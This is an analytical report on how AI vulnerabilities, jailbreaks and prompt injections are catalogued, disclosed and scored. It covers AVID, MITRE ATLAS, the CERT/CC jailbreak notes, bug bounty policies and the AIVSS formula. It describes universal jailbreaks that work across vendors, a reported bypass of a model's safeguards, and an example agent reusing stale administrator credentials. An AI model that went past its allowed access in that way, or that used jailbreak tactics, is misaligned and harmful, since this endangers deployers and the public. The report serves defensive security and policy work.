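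AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. Shortly before the rebuild, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. The old entries covered almost anything automated, including a security robot that fell into a fountain, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, and the crashes involving MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Several of these "vulnerabilities" are single incidents, which suggests that the two were hard to distinguish in practice.

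In early 2026 AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI. Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, lists what this includes: generative models that anyone can download, hosted assistants and programming interfaces, developers' tools and libraries, and complete applications and agents. The older records remain as legacy entries. The release added 277 reports, which came from four kinds of source:

- CVEs in the AI supply chain, from security digests by the company Mileva
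- tests of language models with the tools garak and Inspect, and jailbreak results from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI
- published CVEs for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent
- failures that Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard reported

AVID also stopped adding vulnerability entries because, according to Majumdar, the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID would like to work on a standard definition with other organisations, and until there is one, it records every submission as a report.

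That caution is understandable after the fountain robot, but it leaves deployers to notice patterns across reports themselves. The March list, for example, has reports on five programming tools, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Zed and Eclipse. The reports' titles all describe code execution through the configuration of MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools. A vulnerability entry could have linked the five reports and warned users of other tools with the same design.

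### How much of AVID is new

The March list had 740 reports, 707 of them with 2026 identifiers. It has probably grown since, because Majumdar planned a release every one or two weeks.

| Content of the 2026 reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| garak scans of six models | 511 | 72% |
| Existing CVEs | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN | 66 | 9% |
| Other product failures, with no CVE in the title | 30 | 4% |
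| Benchmark results from Inspect | 7 | 1% |

About one AVID report in eight repeats a CVE, and more than four in five contain evidence about how models behave, which the CVE list lacks. This evidence covers less ground than the number of reports would imply, because garak runs a set of standard attacks, called probes, and AVID files a separate report for each combination of model and probe. Five of the six models have 88 reports each, and Mistral-Small has 71, so the 511 reports are closer to six test sessions than to 511 discoveries. Since there is a report for every probe, AVID apparently publishes the result whether the model did well or badly, and a deployer has to read the score before treating a report as evidence of weakness.

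The repetition helps with comparisons. A company choosing between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it can look up how each did on the same probes, a comparison no CVE record would provide. But all six are models that anyone can download. Companies that rent a hosted model will find less, mostly reports from 0DIN, with a few from Inspect and some scattered product failures.

The 93 CVE reports are a small and uneven selection. At least 33 concern OpenClaw alone. Only one is dated between mid-April 2025 and the end of January 2026, so EchoLeak, the Copilot weakness that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, is missing. GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 is also missing, although another GitLab weakness is included. Four reports have only a CVE number as a title, and one is about Microsoft accounts, with no obvious link to AI. Even the narrower counts of AI-related CVEs reach about 2,000, so a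 search of AVID can't replace a search of the CVE list.

The 30 other product failures may be the most useful part for many deployers, because a search for CVEs could easily miss them. Most concern programming assistants. Six describe ways to bypass guardrails, the filters that deployers put around a model to block attacks, in products from NVIDIA, Protect AI, Vijil, Meta and Microsoft. The CVE rules generally exclude ways to get past an imperfect defence, so there are few other places to record these failures. They matter most to a company that has accepted a weak model because it trusts the filter.

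### Attack methods and harmful events

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Most of its entries are techniques, grouped by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access to a model. ATLAS calls these goals tactics. It also includes mitigations and case studies. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

ATLAS has grown quickly because of AI agents. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and 84 techniques and 42 case studies that November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists roughly 101 techniques as of the May 2026 release. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes a new version every month and has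 made it easier for outsiders to propose additions.

Since September 2025 each technique in ATLAS has also had a maturity level. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work, "demonstrated" means that it has succeeded in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. Users can filter the catalogue by level, so a security team with limited time can start with the methods attackers already use. But the level describes the technique in general, and ATLAS has no scores for individual models. An attack that worked against one company's chatbot may fail against another's.

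The case studies are more specific. One covers a data leak from systems running Ray, a tool for spreading AI workloads over many machines. But according to CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that works on ATLAS with industry, some are based on real attacks and others on realistic red-team exercises, in which hired or in-house experts play the attacker. Readers have to check each case to find out whether criminals were involved.

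A company that plans to let an assistant read email from strangers can use ATLAS as a good source of attacks to include in its tests. The AI Incident Database, which records harm, is a better source for finding out what has gone wrong for others.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't rule on whether every allegation is true, and they use words like "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. The database keeps incidents separate from "issues", which are hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

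In this database, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. A second article about the same event goes under the existing incident. By March 2026 the database had 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to an MIT tracker cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. AVID would count 88 reports from one afternoon of testing a single model, but none of them would be an incident in this database.

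Under the guide's default rule, a security demonstration counts as an incident only if the exploit caused harm outside the test or credibly came close to doing so. A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack is an issue, while a support chatbot manipulated into handing over control of an account is an incident. A weakness can therefore have a CVE identifier and several AVID reports without appearing among the incidents. Its absence may mean only that nobody has publicly documented the harm, since the editors depend heavily on journalists, courts and regulators.

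Each incident has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, including the product or model where known. "Deployer" is defined unusually broadly to include anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, so a fraudster who clones a voice appears in the same field as a hospital or an employer. A company that wants to learn from similar organisations has to filter out such cases. Entries can also include responses, such as a correction or a recall, which may show what the organisation did afterwards but seldom whether the technical weakness remains.

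### Records of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks do not fit well into any of these schemes, because they rarely qualify for a CVE identifier and most never lead to a documented incident. Three organisations still publish records of them, in very different forms.

Most of the 66 AVID reports that appear to come from 0DIN describe one named tactic each for getting past a model's refusals. Fifty-four of the 66 are Measurements and 12 are Issues. Fifty-two have "Multiple Model" in the title, so deployers must open the report to see whether it covers their model. The rest name a product, such as GPT-4o or the image generator DALL-E 3. Results across several models are useful for identifying weaknesses common to the industry, which a company can't avoid by changing supplier.

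Mend.io, a security company, moves further from individual products by giving identifiers to weaknesses described in research papers. Its record *MAI-2024-0044* (2026) covers a class of jailbreak that affects large language models in general, and lists no model, version or fix. Its advice for people who develop or train AI systems is to filter the input more thoroughly and add unusual inputs to the training data. The record also has three severity scores, 6.9, 5.4 and 4.3, each on a different scale, but lists no product on which to check them.

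This is close to the kind of record NVIDIA warned about, which only restates an attack that works on every model. Someone planning tests can still use it as an index to research.

The coordinator CERT/CC has published two notes that call jailbreaks vulnerabilities. The first is *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025, VU#733789). CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times, which is better evidence than most records of model behaviour contain, because someone other than the finder had checked the claim. ChatGPT removed the prompt and displayed a warning about its usage policies, but then answered anyway.

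The note is less clear about whether OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated it, and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust. The quotation doesn't mention a fix for this jailbreak. In the section for suppliers' replies, OpenAI's status is "Unknown", followed by a standard line saying that no statement has been received. A person reading the text would conclude that OpenAI had dealt with the problem, but software that reads only the status field would miss the reported mitigation.

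The second note, VU#667211 (*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, CERT/CC, April 2025), describes one jailbreak that worked on services from eight companies and another that worked on seven of them, with almost identical wording each time. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their reach across the industry increased the risk. The note lists services such as Claude and Gemini without model versions, so it is almost impossible to tell whether a model released since is affected.

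CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had made statements and changed their services, but the note contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X all have the status "Unknown" and no statement. Microsoft, whose Copilot is among the affected services, has no entry in the section that lists these statuses.

DeepSeek's status is "Not Affected", although the same note lists its service as affected by both jailbreaks. The finder had apparently obtained what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters, but the company replied that the model had made them up and no real information had leaked. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked but disagreed about what to call it, much as OpenAI's CVE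 policy separates model behaviour from security. On the form, that disagreement appears as a status that a customer could read as "safe".

Neither note has a CVE identifier or a numerical severity score. CERT/CC has replaced CVSS with a method that sets priorities according to who has to act. For deployers, the notes' lasting value is probably their evidence that one jailbreak can work across most of the market, and that suppliers may not reply in public when it does.

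### The databases compared

The row for 0DIN describes its reports as they appear in AVID's list, and the row for Mend.io describes MAI-2024-0044.

| Database | What is one entry? | Who may submit? | Who checks it? | Model and version? | How exploitable? | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | One occurrence of a failure, or one model's result on one test | Anyone | The AVID team | Usually the model or product; version only if it is part of the name | Test results in most reports | No main field for this |
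| MITRE ATLAS | A technique, mitigation or case study | Anyone may propose one | MITRE | Not for techniques; case studies describe the system | Maturity level of the technique only | Not for techniques; sometimes in case studies |
| AI Incident Database | One event of alleged harm or near harm | Anyone | The database's editors | Product or model where known | No | Sometimes, as a response to the incident |
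| 0DIN | One jailbreak or prompt injection tactic | Researchers, for a reward | 0DIN | "Multiple Model" in most titles | Test results in most reports | Not in the list |
| Mend.io | One general weakness from research | Anyone may suggest one | Mend.io | No | Severity scores, but no test results | No; general advice only |
| CERT/CC notes | One or more related jailbreaks, across suppliers | Outside finders | CERT/CC, which reproduced the first jailbreak | ChatGPT-4o in one note; only services in the other | Described in words, without a score | Yes in the text, but mostly "Unknown" in the status fields |

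## How flaw reports are collected, shared and published

Several of these databases depend on people sending in reports, and many reports never reach them. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide variety of harmful requests. His screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI's bug bounty excludes problems with models and directs people to the email address he used. He received only an automated response, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

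### Whether the developer accepts reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting channels at 264 AI companies drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, search engines, the companies' own websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts. They analysed every passage about AI in the policies they found and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

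Ninety-six of the companies, or 36 per cent, had no visible channel for flaw reports, not even an email address. Another 40 per cent paid for reports, 16 per cent accepted them without paying, and the rest gave only a contact. Only 8 per cent of model developers had no channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. A deployer that builds on such a platform should put little weight on the absence of known weaknesses in it, because outsiders may have had nowhere to report them.

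18 per cent of the companies mention AI in their policies. The share that would accept a report about AI is probably higher, since a general policy may cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has for example fixed a prompt injection weakness although its policy doesn't mention AI. But someone who finds a flaw can't know in advance whether a company with a general policy will accept the report.

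The table shows how many policies explicitly accept or exclude each weakness. A company whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks, for example, isn't counted in either column for them, so the numbers are small.

| Weakness | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
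| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of weaknesses that expose data or let someone act without permission, but they often exclude weaknesses that only affect what the model writes. OpenAI draws a similar line for CVE identifiers. Eight companies explained their exclusions by saying the weaknesses had no demonstrable security impact, and seven by saying the model was behaving as expected. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

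That is a fair position for a security team with limited time, but it leaves a large gap in reporting. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the roughly 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, but only 5 per cent of the companies accept reports about such problems. The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because the incidents come largely from news coverage.

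### What the forms leave out

Even if a finder reaches a reporting form, it may lack a suitable place for information the developer needs. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security bodies and incident databases. The shortest form, OpenAI's on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS has 53. But a form's length is a poor guide to its usefulness. OpenAI's 7-field form covers 11 kinds of information, while its separate form for harmful content has at least 12 fields and covers only 8.

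Most forms have no separate fields for the model's exact version or the access route. If a model leaks data only inside one coding tool, but the report names just the model, the developer may try the attack on its own website, see nothing wrong and close the case. If the report becomes a public record, deployers can't tell whether it applies to the version and route they use.

People who receive reports also told the researchers that they urgently need to know whether the finder has already made the flaw public or is about to. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include that question.

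Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Having to identify themselves may deter some finders, because testing a model for harmful output can break the developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the legal protections companies offer security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. However, a developer can't easily ask an anonymous finder for a missing version number.

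### One form, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to deal with these problems. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine whether the finder reports a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions appear later. Answering "yes" to the third question stops the submission, because merely possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. The finder then gets directions to the proper authorities.

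The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required, and finders who can't identify the model can choose "unknown". The form produces a single file that software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. The file is also designed to convert into the formats that CVE, AVID and CERT/CC use.

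The evidence mostly concerns whether people can use the form. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting flaws they had found earlier, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the ambiguous terms and missing options the researchers pointed out. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads finders to send more reports or developers to deal with them faster. The people they consulted were experts, mostly from North American and European organisations, so ordinary chatbot users might find the form harder to use.

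FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, lets someone who finds a flaw report it to eight companies with one submission. The companies don't have to reply, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that FLARE-AI's success depends on developers choosing to engage with it.

### Why a fix may stop at one developer

Some jailbreaks, like those in CERT/CC's second note, work on several developers' models, but a fix usually covers only one model. The developer that hears about the jailbreak can train its model to refuse or add a filter, while the other models stay vulnerable until somebody tells their developers. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

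The person who finds a flaw usually has to tell the other affected developers, but may have signed away the right to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but finders must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, participants may not reveal jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. It is legally unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

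In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a separate programme, with less restrictive terms, for jailbreaks that make its model Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may warn other developers, and may publish once they coordinate the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does.

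Developers have a reason not to disclose flaws, because warning others about them helps competitors. Written records of a known risk may also help people who later sue for negligence, which gives developers some incentive not to acknowledge flaw reports.

Reports can also stop at a company lower in the supply chain. A finder who tricks a travel company's chatbot may not know whose model it runs on. If the travel company blocks the attack in its own application and tells nobody, the model's developer and the developer's other customers won't know about it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward such reports or disclose which AI services they depend on. A deployer that buys a chatbot from another company could reasonably require both in the contract.

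### What developers share privately

The main known channel between developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what it covers:

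- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and poisoned data
- threats, such as attempts to get unauthorised access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their models or improve safeguards. They have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

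The Forum reports that the channel its members use to share weaknesses has led to concrete improvements at those firms, but it gives no figures for how many weaknesses they shared or fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the channel. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to OpenAI normally reaches Google.

Membership is another limit. Of the eight companies in CERT/CC's note, five belong to the Forum, while DeepSeek, Mistral and X do not. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. The agreement also concentrates on the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI, so a prompt injection that leaks one firm's email may not qualify. The Forum says this narrow scope keeps the information useful to the teams that receive it. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal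 duty to report. Deploying a model does not give a company access to the shared information, and deployers benefit only if a member improves a model they use.

Important details can get lost even when the companies involved share a channel. In June 2026 the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, doesn't mention the Forum's channel.

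After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic quickly trained a filter, which by 30 June blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, which caused some disruption for deployers.

### Can existing reporting methods carry over?

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that better reporting forms and channels will not be enough if they copy existing methods. They say any attempt to adapt those methods to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail".

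Reporting schemes for AI incidents concentrate on harm. The one from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, has 29 fields on matters such as who was hurt, but none on the attacker. Schemes for conventional software assume a bug that people can locate, inspect and fix, and Bieringer and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't suit a model:

- The model and its data are often trade secrets, so others can't check the report.
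- The cause may lie in the data, the weights or the code, and may be impossible to prove.
- The same general weaknesses affect virtually every model, and defences are immature.
- The importance of a weakness depends on the use. A vision system that confuses red and green is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout.

They conclude that reports should focus on which weaknesses attackers exploit, and in what kind of system, because experts already know the weaknesses exist. To protect trade secrets, someone could work out the underlying cause of an incident and reproduce it on a public model. An independent body would receive the reports, check the reproductions and publish sensitive information only in aggregate.

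The diagnosis is more convincing than the prediction of failure. An ordinary CVE record gave GitLab's customers usable version numbers, even though the weakness came partly from how a model processes text. The proposed alternative is also untested. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the underlying cause of a flaw may be impossible, and without knowing the cause, reproducing the flaw on another model could mislead.

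FLARE-AI takes the opposite approach and sends reports about models to existing institutions. Yet Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth helped write both papers. The two positions are compatible if existing institutions can handle reports with much more detail about the model and its use than the CVE format was designed to hold.

### How much detail to publish

Deployers want the exact input that caused a failure so they can test it on their own systems, with their own filters and tools, but attackers want it too. For ordinary software, an embargo resolves much of this conflict, because customers can usually install a fix by the time the details are published. But a weakness that a model learned in training may have no complete fix to wait for. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

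CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued for fuller publication in an older report, *Securing AI*. It said people who find flaws should inform users as well as suppliers, because suppliers can often only partly repair a machine-learning system, which leaves more of the security decisions to users. It also recommended providing working examples of attacks, because many systems are tailored to their users and a deployer may not know whether its own is vulnerable until it tries one. CSET saw limited danger in this, since attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and often failed outside the laboratory.

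That reassurance is weaker now that almost identical wording can work on eight companies' services. Publication can also harm people who have no system to test, such as members of the public attacked with a weapon made from a jailbreak's instructions. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks accounts for this risk. It gives a public technique the highest score for discoverability and gives zero to one that a trusted finder keeps confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity.

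Supporters of publication can answer that secrecy protects little if other people can easily find the same flaw. Research by one of the two researchers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Hiding one jailbreak among hundreds may not slow a determined attacker much, but it still denies less skilled people a ready-made one.

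Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour delayed publication. Under their proposal, an independent clearinghouse would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give the developers a limited time to fix the flaw, and then help the finder publish. No single developer could suppress the finding, and the public would see statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also supported disclosure programmes for ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

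Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which would make a deadline of a few months unrealistic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks, which supports their reply, at least for a single technique.

Their proposal has a different drawback for deployers. Finders could describe their work in general terms after the deadline, but the full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential. A deployer would learn that its model had a weakness but would not get the prompts to test for it.

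Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets", which could fill that gap. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, giving developers time to prepare before each release. A batch would also let a deployer test many variations of an attack, which is more informative than checking whether a filter stops one known sentence. But a large collection of working attacks would also be useful to criminals, so somebody would have to decide who may have it and when.

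Restricted sharing avoids most of that risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange complete jailbreaks, and the Forum intends to circulate other tools it considers too sensitive to release publicly. The people with the most power to repair a model get the full details. Critics reply that secrecy also protects developers' reputations and prevents outsiders from seeing whether a repair was slow or never happened.

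How much detail to publish probably depends on who can act on it. An ordinary deployer could do little with the full text of a jailbreak for weapons information, so it loses almost nothing if that text stays within a small group. Prompt injection puts the deployer's own data at risk, and the deployer can respond by removing a tool or limiting what the assistant may read. For these flaws, publishing a working test example after a short embargo seems better than indefinite secrecy, even if the developer's fix is only partial.

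## Severity scores for software and for AI agents

Most CVE records include a severity score from 0 to 10, which helps deployers decide how quickly to act on a flaw. The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 "high", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium" and anything lower "low". The score measures how easy an attack would be and how much damage it would do, but not how likely an attack is.

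### A CVSS score for ChromaDB

ChromaDB is an open-source database that AI applications use to look up relevant passages of text. In May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer published CVE-2026-45829, a flaw that lets someone without an account run malicious code on a ChromaDB server. NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026) shows a severity score of 10.0 from HiddenLayer and none from NVD's analysts.

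The score summarises a vector, a string of abbreviations that gives the assessor's rating on each of eleven metrics. ChromaDB's vector begins with AV:N/AC:L, meaning an Attack Vector of "network" and an Attack Complexity of "low". The first five metrics in the table describe how an attack happens, and the rest describe its consequences.

| Metric in CVSS version 4 | What it describes | ChromaDB |
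|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physically present | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get around built-in defences | Low |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether the attack needs particular conditions in the target's setup | None |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What kind of account the attacker needs | None |
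| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None |
| Vulnerable System impact (VC, VI, VA) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the product itself | High for all three |
| Subsequent System impact (SC, SI, SA) | The same losses in other systems | High for all three |

To turn CVSS vectors into scores, FIRST sorted the possible combinations into 270 groups and asked experts to compare their severity. Even a CVSS score therefore reflects how experts ranked severity rather than measured damage.

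Optional metrics adjust the score. The threat metric records whether attackers already use the flaw, only a demonstration exists, or neither. If nobody fills it in, the calculation uses the worst value, so this metric can only lower a score. The environmental metrics let a deployer replace any of the eleven values with one that fits its own installation. The deployer can also state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there, and whether an attack could injure people. NixOS's *CVE-2026-45829*, from the security tracker of a Linux distribution, lists environmental values that repeat the published ones, leaving each user to adapt them.

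For a time, the main option for ChromaDB deployers was to change the environment, because GitLab's advisory database listed versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected and listed no fix. The table shows how much two such changes lower the severity score.

| ChromaDB installation | Values changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | None | 10.0, critical |
| Attackers need an ordinary account | PR to Low | 9.4, critical |
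| A compromised server can't affect other systems | SC, SI and SA to None | 9.3, critical |
| Both of these | All four | 8.7, high |

OSV's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026) lists the same 9.4 score for a related ChromaDB flaw that does require an account. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, scores vectors identical to the other two at 9.3 and 8.7.

A deployer has to check that a control stops this attack before lowering the score for it. Attackers can exploit CVE-2026-45829 before ChromaDB checks who is connecting, so switching on ChromaDB's own login wouldn't justify the lower score. A separate gateway that checks accounts before requests reach the server would justify it. Even with both changes, the score stays high because an attacker who gets through still controls the whole server.

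Small differences in wording can also change a score. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* describes the attack as possible "provided that" a setting for outside code is on, while in NVD's description the attacker supplies that setting. Someone who read only Red Hat's version might think an installation with the setting off is safe and lower the score for Attack Requirements.

Trained scorers disagree too, as GitLab and NVD did over CVE-2024-3303. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* compares three scores for another ChromaDB flaw under the older CVSS version 3: 8.1 from Red Hat, 8.8 from NVD and 8.1 in the CVE record. All three scores use the same values for how the attack works, so they must differ on its consequences.

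The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, which severity scores do not measure. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-45829* lists an EPSS estimate of 0.17 per cent for that flaw on 24 May 2026. The flaw can have the maximum CVSS score and still be unlikely to be attacked in that period.

### What CVSS leaves out about models

CVSS suits the ChromaDB vulnerability because the malicious code either runs or doesn't. A prompt injection may work on one attempt in fifty, and CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Its Attack Complexity metric can only be "low" or "high", and neither value describes well an attacker who can send a thousand emails at almost no cost.

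Partial fixes are just as hard to express. If a developer retrains a model so that an injection succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts instead of 40, the deployer is safer, but every value in the vector, and therefore the score, may stay the same. CVSS version 3 had an optional metric for the status of a fix, but FIRST dropped it in version 4.

The consequences also depend on what the deployer has connected to the assistant. The same injection might produce a bad summary if the assistant can only read one document, and a data breach if it can search a company's mail and send messages. A supplier has to choose one set of values for all its customers, but a deployer can correct them with the environmental metrics. OWASP recommends rating Subsequent System impact by everything a compromised agent can reach, including through other agents. CVSS can therefore account for permissions better than for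 success rates, if someone makes these adjustments.

Jailbreaks fit least well, since the harm often comes from what the model writes rather than from damage to a computer system. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks adds up four ratings to reach a level from 0 to 4. The ratings cover how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other ratings. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

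Under this scale, a jailbreak's severity changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used software library. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output gets level 0. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

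### The AIVSS formula

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for what an agent can do. OWASP argues that an agent multiplies the damage from ordinary flaws because it can chain them together and turn text into actions. It gives the example of a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor.

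The OWASP AIVSS project released version 0.8 of its scoring system on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). That version was still current in July, when Westcott reviewed it in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026).

An assessor starts with a CVSS version 4 base score and rates the agent on ten "amplification factors". Each gets 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The score then follows from two equations:

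Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10, and the agent's characteristics add part of that gap to the score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and interprets it using the same severity bands as CVSS.

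Assessors use 0.97 and 1.00 unless they can justify other values. OWASP chose 0.97 because many attacks on agents are plain text, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work. It set the mitigation factor to 1.00, which assumes weak safeguards, because safeguards around agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. This factor can't go below 0.67 because OWASP believes no safeguard removes all the risk from an unpredictable agent.

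### One agent with broad and narrow permissions

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them without further checks. An attacker with an ordinary account could gain full control of the system the agent administers, which gives a CVSS score of 8.7. The table compares OWASP's ratings for this agent with ratings for a hypothetical restricted version. In that version, a person approves each action, the tools come from a short approved list, and the agent can change identity only for a specific tool.

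| Factor | Rated 0 if the agent… | Rated 1 if the agent… | Broad | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | needs approval for every action | acts alone in critical systems | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | has read-only tools or none | has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | takes only structured input | acts directly on plain-language prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Context | ignores its surroundings | bases decisions on broad data about them | 1 | 1 |
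| Non-determinism | always responds the same way | varies widely, with weak limits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | leaves a full record of its decisions | acts for reasons nobody can trace | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | has no memory | remembers across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | has one fixed account | takes on different roles as it runs | 1 | 0.5 |
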